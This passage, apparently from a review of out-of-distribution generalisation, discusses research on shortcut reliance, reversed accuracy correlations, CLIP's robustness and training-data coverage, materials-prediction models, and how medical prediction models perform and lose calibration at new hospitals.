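The same problem affects tests of language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer questions about a text, a task for which researchers had already documented shortcuts. They compared OOD test sets by how well each one indicated a model's resistance to those shortcuts. The sets varied greatly, and some were worse indicators than a simple ID test, partly because the training data and the OOD sets contained the same shortcuts. A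 test set from a new source can therefore fail to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts.

### Searching for cases where the line reverses

Even if a collection as a whole has a rising line, it may contain many cases on which the better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them. It has four steps:

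1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
2. Record which models classify each OOD case correctly.
3. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for the S cases on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on those cases again, using models that played no part in the search.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long. The program instead gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

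correlation(acc_ID, acc_OOD) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

where acc_OOD is each model's accuracy on the weighted cases, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. A case that only the weaker models classify correctly lowers the correlation, so it tends to receive a high weight.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the settings and 20% for the final measurement. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they list for each collection. The last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

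| Collection | Size of the subset (share of all OOD cases) | Correlation on all cases | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
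| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray collection has a reversed subset that makes up more than half of the collection. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for the PACS subset and the hospital 5 subset. A few extreme models may explain the negative figures for those two subsets.

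To check whether the reversed cases were simply difficult ones, the researchers compared each subset with the same number of cases that models most often got wrong, and with a random selection. For subsets of 20,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.97 on the selected cases, −0.07 on the hardest ones and 0.85 on the random ones, so the selected X-rays were not just the hardest. The check is less convincing for hospital 5, where the 2,500 hardest images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the images that OODSelect chose.

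### Whether the search creates the result

A method that searches for negative correlations will tend to find them, so a negative correlation it finds may be due more to the search than to the models. Miller and colleagues had already noted that the linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new conditions can fail if someone chooses the new conditions using knowledge of the models being tested.

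The final measurement used different models from the search, which answers part of this objection. If the weaker models in the search had classified some cases correctly only by luck, the negative correlation would have vanished in the new models. It persisted, even when the two sets of models had different types of architecture, though its strength then changed. The subsets therefore reflect something stable about those cases and the models trained on that data.

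That stable property could be a spurious correlation, but wrong labels in the test set would have the same effect. In a task with two classes, a model that is right 90% of the time matches a wrong label only 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time matches it 30% of the time. The better model therefore scores lower on every batch of mislabelled cases, whichever models researchers hold back. The comparison with the hardest cases doesn't rule this out, because nearly all models may fail those cases, which leaves no differences to correlate.

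Another of the paper's experiments provides better evidence against wrong labels as the cause of the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text and had no specific training for these tasks. On the selected image subsets, the correlations for these models were strongly positive, with the weakest ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong test labels should have penalised the better models in this group too, so the reversal probably comes from something the other models learned from the familiar data. That could be a spurious correlation or, for the X-rays, a difference in how the hospitals' datasets define an abnormal finding, which would be concept shift. The researchers caution that the result does not prove these general models are robust, since both sets of images may have been new to them, or both familiar.

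The reversal can also come from a small part of a subset. Suppose the better models do worse on 1,000 X-rays. Adding 9,000 X-rays that every model classifies correctly makes the subset ten times as large and raises every score, but the models stay in the same order, so the rank correlation is just as negative. The figure of 77% for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

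A correlation also does not measure how large the differences in accuracy are. In an invented example, model A has higher in-distribution accuracy than model B. Model A scores 70% on the selected three-quarters of the cases and 90% on the rest, while model B scores 72% and 60%. Model A is slightly less accurate on the selected cases, but its overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 69% for model B.

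The subsets are relevant to a new hospital only if its patients would resemble the selected cases. A random sample of the same X-rays kept the positive correlation, so a hospital with a similar mix of patients should see it too, though a specialist clinic might not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, were only about a tenth more common in the X-ray subset. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not find the reversed cases either. To show that a reversal matters in practice, researchers would need to describe a group of patients in advance, collect new cases that fit the description and find that models that do better in familiar conditions do worse on those cases.

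OODSelect shows that an average can hide groups of cases on which ID accuracy is misleading, but not that the average itself is wrong or that the correlation would reverse at most new hospitals. The conference version's abstract states that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of cases. The evidence supports this wording better than the preprint's, which is that the correlation is "often" an artifact.

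### Using a line before anyone has tested the new condition

Despite these challenges, the original finding still holds for many shifts and ordinary collections of models. A model that is clearly better in the familiar condition is usually also better in the new one, on average across cases. But critics have shown that this pattern can fail for a whole hospital, for a group of patients or for models that have memorised wrong labels. Even when performance in the two conditions rises together, that is not evidence that the models avoid shortcuts.

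Each shift has its own line, so the general pattern is not enough to predict a model's actual score. To find the line, researchers must test several other models on labelled cases from the new condition, although they can sometimes estimate it from how often models agree on unlabelled cases. For example, a hospital might be choosing between two models with ID accuracies of 95% and 85%. If nobody has tested any model on its patients, the 95% model is the more reasonable choice, provided nothing suggests that it relies on a shortcut. But the hospital cannot tell from the ID scores whether that model's accuracy there will be 93% or 70%. If the models had scored 95% and 94.5% instead, their ID scores would be weak evidence even of which one to choose, since models with equal ID accuracy differed by up to 45 points on Camelyon17.

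## Large pretrained models: general robustness or wider coverage

Many developers now start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from hundreds of millions of examples, mostly gathered from the internet. Some pretrained models are far more accurate in altered conditions than older models that are equally accurate in familiar conditions. Researchers disagree about whether pretrained models generalise better or their training data simply included the altered conditions.

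### How CLIP learns

The dispute began with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each text into a list of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes the training task: given an image, the model must find the text that belongs to it among 32,768 randomly chosen texts. This is contrastive training, because the model learns by comparing the right pairing with wrong ones. The probability that it gives to text j for image i is

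p_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where s_ij is the similarity between the two lists of numbers, multiplied by a scaling factor. Training minimises the average of −ln p_ii, the penalty for giving the true text a low probability, along with a matching penalty for finding the right image for each text. Suppose there are only three texts, and their similarities to a photograph of a dog are 4 for the true text and 2 and 1 for the others. The model gives the true text a probability of 84%. If training raises the 4 to 5, the probability rises to 94%.

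To use CLIP as a classifier, developers write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and choose the text most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task.

### CLIP on altered versions of ImageNet

OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of the standard ImageNet test photographs correctly, but their scores on other versions of the test differed greatly.

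| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and against random backgrounds | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 of the 1,000 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% |
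| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a model closely related to ResNet-101 misclassified them. The other rows still show a large gain in effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the common trend predicts.

OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" by learning whatever raises their score on one benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost ten percentage points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve, so what the classifier learned was mostly useful on ImageNet. This result does not explain how CLIP learned to recognise sketches.

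### Data, language or training method

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images alone, since more of the same data only moves a model along the common line.

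One test of the effect of language used 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with their original titles, descriptions and tags recovered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. One network was trained on the photographs and texts by CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on standard test images and accuracy under changed conditions, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with OpenAI's trained language component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

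They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and removing nearly all the language. A CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the altered versions. A second network learned from the same photographs without captions, and was then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, so its effective robustness was similar without any language model.

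Contrastive training was not the cause either, since networks trained this way on ImageNet alone showed little or no effective robustness. Rewording the class descriptions sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training data account for almost all of CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this conclusion with its finding that models trained on any of six other image-text collections were robust, but those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the data, but their experiments do not isolate diversity, because replacing ImageNet with Flickr photographs changes many things at once. A varied collection might teach a network features that work in new conditions, or it might just include images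 similar to those in the tests, such as sketches.

### Removing the images most like the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues investigated this second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION, a public collection of images and texts from the web. About 3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

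The researchers combined 200 million LAION images with the ImageNet training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph, using another CLIP model to measure similarity. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was, which left a collection no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained without the 8.3 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8% on that test set, down from 50.2% with them included. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the removed images explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ObjectNet, removing the most similar images lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

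But the procedure removed only images that closely resembled a test image. If it removed a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) followed up in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by trying to remove every image in the style of the test. They divided images into natural ones, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, which simplify it. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used them to train classifiers, which sorted the other 200 million. They set the classifiers to leave out doubtful cases, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural or as renditions were correctly sorted.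 This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because some supposed renditions were photographs.

The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 study's most thorough removal, more than 11 million, were renditions. That study had shown that CLIP does not depend on close copies of the test images, but the study's models had still trained on many sketches and paintings.

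The researchers then trained CLIP models on equal-sized collections of about 57 million images each and averaged their accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

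A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on the random sample. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger ones. The random sample also contained many images that the classifiers had marked as doubtful, such as photographs with drawn elements, and these may have improved the model's accuracy on renditions. The second row avoids this problem because the only change was replacing some natural images with clear renditions.

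### How much coverage explains

Training-data coverage explains most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained networks on renditions, such as sketches and art. When CLIP was trained without renditions, its effective robustness on them fell close to that of the ImageNet-trained networks. The study's abstract concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

That claim is too strong. A model that had seen almost no renditions still scored 17.8% on these tests, where random guessing would score below 1%, so it had learned something that carries over. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so natural images help models learn from renditions.

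CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs has no such clear explanation. The model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as the one trained on unfiltered LAION. Renditions therefore add no noticeable robustness on these test sets, and the 2023 study found that close copies add very little. Wider coverage could still explain the advantage, because neither study removed every photograph with an odd angle or background. To test this, researchers would have to define such photographs and filter them out, which is harder than filtering out sketches.

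Further evidence suggests that CLIP's robustness has limits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing images. OpenAI reported that CLIP correctly read only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for humans, and gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that its training data did not cover.

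### Conditions that only look new

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a condition as new when it lies well within what a model has learned. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) show how common this can be in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They studied models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when its elements combine. In each of more than 700 tests, they removed one kind of material from the training data, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on the removed materials.

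Most of these tests were easy. The measure was R², which here is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%. When the researchers left out crystal symmetries instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry, so removing all cubic crystals still leaves many that are nearly cubic.

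New elements were easy for a different reason. These models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. Even if no training material contains magnesium, these properties place it among elements that the training data does include. One-hot encoding instead gives each element its own position in a list, with a 1 if the element is present and a 0 if it is not. Without magnesium in the training materials, its position is always 0 and the model learns nothing about it. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, likewise found that describing elements by physical properties significantly improves predictions for unfamiliar materials. Whether a model can handle a new condition therefore depends on how its developers represent the inputs, as well as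 on which cases they collect.

Li and colleagues checked this by mapping the features a model used and measuring how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted a test material as covered if the density exceeded a threshold.

| Materials left out of training | Share of them that the training data still covered |
|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
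| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Large models' success on materials with five or more elements was more likely interpolation between familiar cases than the new, emergent ability earlier researchers had described, since the training data covered 92% of these materials. Predictions for oxygen compounds were poor overall, but R² was above 0.9 for the few that the training data covered and close to 0 for the rest. Training-data density does not match error exactly, so the map is more reliable for separating groups of easy and difficult cases than for assessing a single material.

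More training data helped only when it covered materials like those in the test. Errors fell steadily as the training set grew for materials with five or more elements, but they rose fivefold for hydrogen compounds when the researchers increased the training set from about 10,000 hydrogen-free materials to a million. The extra examples strengthened a pattern that does not hold for hydrogen compounds, and the model increasingly overestimated their energies. Even so, ALIGNN's predictions for hydrogen compounds in the smaller database had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they could still help chemists rank candidates.

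People can also underestimate how novel test data will be for a model. Li and colleagues cite studies in which models did badly on a newer version of the same materials database, a change that sounds much smaller than removing an element.

### Misleading cues in vision-language models

A pretrained model can learn a shortcut even in conditions that its training data covers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested for such shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. For example, a model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

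The SpuriVerse benchmark covers 124 different spurious correlations. To build it, researchers began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more.

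On the original 124 questions, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from random guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Models can score below chance because the misleading feature draws them towards a particular wrong answer. The low scores also reflect how Yang and colleagues chose the questions, especially for GPT-4o, because they chose questions it had answered wrongly. SpuriVerse shows that varied training does not remove every shortcut, but it does not measure how often shortcuts cause errors, because the 124 questions are only about 0.2% of the original pool. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may do better.

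Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the spurious correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unseen ones rose from 35% to 46% after training on original questions, and to 78% after training on the generated images. The test included only about 25 questions, but such a large rise suggests that the model had learned to ignore misleading features in general. It also did about 14% worse on ordinary questions, perhaps because some of its shortcuts had helped there.

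In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the other kind of failure, in which the training data hardly cover the condition. They tested models that handle both images and text on specialised material, such as medical and molecular images. The models struggled beyond common training domains, which Zhang and colleagues say limits their use without adaptation. Adding a few solved examples to the model's instructions helped significantly. This supplies some coverage after training, but it has the same weakness, since the improvement was vulnerable when the examples came from a different domain than the test cases, had different proportions of labels or contained different spurious correlations.

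### What the dispute means for a user

Most of CLIP's success on sketches came from training on renditions, so it is only weak evidence that CLIP can handle a style missing from its training data. A museum that only wants to sort its drawings has no reason to care why a model is good at drawings. The reason matters if the museum also wants to use the model on images that the training data may lack, such as X-ray scans of paintings. Success on sketches would be a better reason to expect success on the scans if it came from a general ability to handle new styles.

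Whether a benchmark is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but LAION contains millions of similar images. Researchers can search LAION for a given style, but OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) advises caution about CLIP's reported robustness because outsiders cannot check how much the training and test images overlap.

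## How medical prediction models fare at new hospitals

Medicine has one of the best records of how models perform in new conditions. Researchers have tested hundreds of medical models on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and several teams have collected the results.

### Intensive care

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that use routine hospital records to warn of a sudden decline in intensive-care patients. The models predicted events such as death, kidney injury or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) up to seven days ahead. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) had externally validated the model, but the share rose from 7% of those published in 2018 to about 24% within five years.

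For the 82 studies that reported AUROC, the researchers compared the model's score on familiar data with its score at the new hospital.

| Change in AUROC at the new hospital | |
|---|---|
| Average | −0.037 (95% credible interval −0.052 to −0.027) |
| Models that lost more than 0.05 | 49.5% |
| Models that changed by 0.05 or less | 45% |
| Models that gained more than 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Largest loss | −0.391 |
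| Largest gain | +0.140 |

The average fall of 0.037 would take a model from 0.850 to 0.813, a loss of about a tenth of its advantage over random ranking. This average may seem too small, since nearly half of the models lost more than 0.05. It is probably small because Rockenschaub and colleagues used a statistical method that gives little weight to extreme results, so very large losses affect it less than they would affect an ordinary average. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any single model. Models that predicted death lost about as much as the others, although hospitals record deaths more reliably than they record sepsis or kidney injury.

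Some of the fall in performance may come from how researchers chose the algorithm, not from the new hospital. When a study compared several algorithms, the researchers used the one that had scored best on the familiar data, and luck had probably raised that score a little.

### Radiology and other fields

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning on medical images from 2015 to 2019. About a third used external data. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on external data, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. The fall was 10% or less in 60 of the 77. Radiology studies use several measures, including accuracy, AUROC and how well a computer-drawn outline of an organ overlaps with a doctor's, so the 6% is not directly comparable with the intensive-care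 figures.

External validation is uncommon elsewhere too. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found it in 9 of 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its complications. *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* reports that developers have tested only about 39% of models in that field on independent patients. In one example from the review, sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches, fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

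### A worse model or more similar patients

A model's AUROC can be lower at a new hospital even if its predictions are no worse, because AUROC falls when the patients' risks are more alike there.

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 models on new patients. Van Calster and colleagues report that the median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop the models and 0.64 in the new data, a fall of 0.12. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median in the new data was 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the new patients being more alike. This is plausible because the new data came from clinical trials, which often enrol similar patients. The remaining two thirds suggests that the models predicted less well. Gulati and colleagues conclude that using such models on new populations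 carries a substantial risk of harm.

Differences between patients can also raise a model's score. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian-cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries, in which every model had a higher AUROC at specialist cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at other hospitals (0.85 to 0.93). Rockenschaub and colleagues treat a marked rise in score at a new hospital as a sign that the two groups of patients differ too much for a fair comparison.

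One suggested check is to train a second model on the new hospital's own data to estimate what is achievable there. Suppose an imported model scores 0.88 at the hospital where it was developed and 0.78 at the new one. If the local model scores 0.79, the imported model is doing about as well as can be expected with those patients. If the local model scores 0.90, the imported model is failing to use predictive information in the data. The local model may be overfitted, so its score is best treated as an upper limit.

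### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

AUROC can also hold steady while the predicted risks become badly wrong. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average predicted risk of death** | 5.6% | 7.6% |
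| **Patients who died** | 4.1% | 2.8% |

AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so the model still distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients well. But by the end it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised the predicted risks, while better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had probably lowered the actual risks. A surgeon who took the predictions literally might have refused to operate on people who would have benefited, and a hospital with average results would have appeared to prevent almost two thirds of its expected deaths.

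EuroSCORE lost its calibration without being moved to a new country, so a model can become miscalibrated just by staying in use. The same happened to several models of kidney injury that researchers developed from the 2003 records of American veterans' hospitals. Up to 2012, the models kept an AUROC near 0.75 but increasingly overestimated the risk, whichever algorithm the researchers had used.

This kind of error can be easy to correct. If every prediction is too high by a similar factor, a hospital can multiply each patient's predicted odds by the same number, which statisticians call adjusting the intercept. For EuroSCORE in 2011, multiplying the odds by about 0.35 would turn a predicted risk of 7.6% into 2.8%, and a predicted risk of 20% into 8%. This adjustment does not change the AUROC.

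*Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use* describes an example of this correction. Researchers had developed a model from births in New York City to predict which mothers would need hospital care after going home. They tested it in South Carolina and Florida, where more people live in rural areas. The model ranked the mothers by risk about as well as it had in New York, but it overestimated their risk. Adjusting the intercept fixed the calibration. The researchers also tried adding each mother's distance from the hospital and how rural her home area was, but neither helped noticeably.

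Gulati and colleagues likewise found that updating the cardiovascular models could substantially reduce the risk of harm. But a hospital needs to know what happened to its own patients to choose the right correction, and a correction from one hospital may not suit another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 35% fewer deaths than the model predicted. However, the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for another group would probably fall, ran from 77% fewer deaths than predicted to 89% more. A hospital that lowered all its predictions to match the average could have made them worse.

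### Sepsis alarms

A model that ranks patients well may still be useless in practice. The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019 was a competition to predict sepsis early from intensive-care records. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that the models' AUROC, a measure of how well they rank patients by risk, generally fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the models on usefulness, which depended on predicting sepsis between 12 hours before it began and 3 hours after. On that measure, the predictions at the new hospital scored worse than making no predictions.

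An invented example shows one way this can happen. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis. It values each timely alarm at 1 point and subtracts 0.1 points for each false alarm, because false alarms waste staff time. The model raises an alarm when a patient's score passes a fixed threshold. At a second hospital, the model ranks patients equally well but gives everyone a higher score, perhaps because nurses there take measurements more often.

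| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarms for patients with sepsis** | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| **False alarms** | 95 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
| **Points** | 40 − 9.5 = 30.5 | 48 − 57 = −9 |

Without the model, the new hospital would have 0 points. It could get back to 30.5 by raising the threshold, but only if it noticed the problem. Alarms can also come too late to be useful, for instance after doctors have started treatment, without affecting the ranking.

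Sepsis models have also failed in ordinary use. The best-known case is a proprietary model from Epic, an American hospital software company. Hospitals had already widely adopted the model when an independent evaluation, published in 2021, found that it performed much worse than anticipated. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite the case as evidence of a gap between advertised and actual benefits.

Averages of the published research can leave out that result. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies and obtained an average AUROC of 0.913. They searched for Epic's model by name but discussed it separately, to avoid mixing evaluations of commercial products with studies that mainly developed new models. Their 95% prediction interval for a similar model in a new setting is 0.660 to 0.983, which ranges from mediocre to nearly perfect.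 Even that range may be too optimistic for a new hospital, because 25 of the 34 studies tested their models only on data from the original source.

### Ten models for Parkinson's disease

In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) examined 264 studies of models that distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from others, using data ranging from brain scans to handwriting. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Only 20 studies had tested a model on independent data, and only 10 of those gave figures that allow a direct comparison.

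| What the model analysed | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Brain waves (EEG) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several kinds of data combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| Brain waves | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Brain waves | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96% | 67% |
| Voice | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
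| Body fluids | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voice | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Handwriting | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | 38% to 65% |

Performance fell for eight models and rose for two. Five of the ten stayed within about four percentage points of their original accuracy, while others lost most of their usefulness. The handwriting model was tested on languages it had not trained on, and in the worst of them its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disease) was below the 50% expected from guessing. The type of data does not explain the pattern, since the largest gain and the largest loss of accuracy were both on brain scans. Some of the tests were also very small. The model that fell to 67% was tested on only 40 new scans, so its true accuracy could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

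High scores on familiar data can be misleading. A brain scan consists of many slices, and some developers split the slices at random between training and testing. Slices from the same patient then appear in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a study in which accuracy was close to 100% with this kind of split but only about 67% when the researchers kept each patient's slices in the same set, without any change of hospital. A model tested on randomly split slices will therefore score lower at a new hospital even if the new patients are no harder for it than the old ones.

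### Similar models with different outcomes

Two models with the same purpose and the same developers can also fare differently. *Development and Validation of a Novel Risk Calculator* describes two models that predict which pregnant women and new mothers with HIV in Kenya will have poorly controlled infection or other problems with their care. The model for women who already knew they had HIV had an AUROC of 0.883 in development and 0.843 in external validation. The AUROC of the model for newly diagnosed women fell from 0.637 to 0.463, although the 95% confidence interval for the second figure (0.347 to 0.597) includes 0.5, so the model may have been no worse than chance. Its AUROC was already low in development, so a hospital could have known the model was weak without any external test.

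A model can also perform as well in a new country as in the one where it was developed. *Machine Learning in Predicting Wound Healing and Limb Salvage Outcomes* reports that a model for injured patients had an AUROC of 0.95 on the American patients used to develop it and 0.97 on patients in a British registry. It was the only model in the review that researchers had tested on an outside population.

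A model whose performance falls at a new hospital may still be competitive with what doctors already use. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* tested models that predict which children with dengue fever will become dangerously ill. The researchers trained the models in Vietnam and tested them in Thailand. To measure how much the two groups of children differed, they also trained a model to distinguish them. Its AUROC was 0.84, so the groups were fairly easy to tell apart. The dengue models' AUROC for predicting shock, a life-threatening complication, was 11% lower on average in Thailand.

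The researchers then compared one of the models with the World Health Organization's list of warning signs, which doctors can use without a computer. For shock, the model produced far fewer false positives in Thailand (13% against 47%) but more false negatives (26% against 6%). A crowded hospital might value having fewer false positives, but more false negatives mean missing more children who are about to become critically ill. The fall in AUROC between the countries does not show which method is better for Thailand.

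### A test in Nigeria

Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports a test of a model that researchers trained on Asian data to identify high-risk pregnancies from a woman's age, blood pressure, blood glucose and a few other measurements. The researchers applied it to 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

| | Familiar data | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
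| **AUROC** | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| **Average calibration error** | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| **Sensitivity, at a false-positive rate of 20%** | 95.7% | 74.5% |

Of every 1,000 high-risk women, the model would miss 43 in the familiar condition and 255 in Nigeria, about six times as many. Its predicted probabilities were wrong by 23 percentage points on average, so a clinic could not rely on them. But the model still ranked women by risk much better than chance. Its AUROC of 0.865 was higher than the median for cardiovascular models on their own development data. A clinic that used the model only to decide whom to examine first might still find it helpful.

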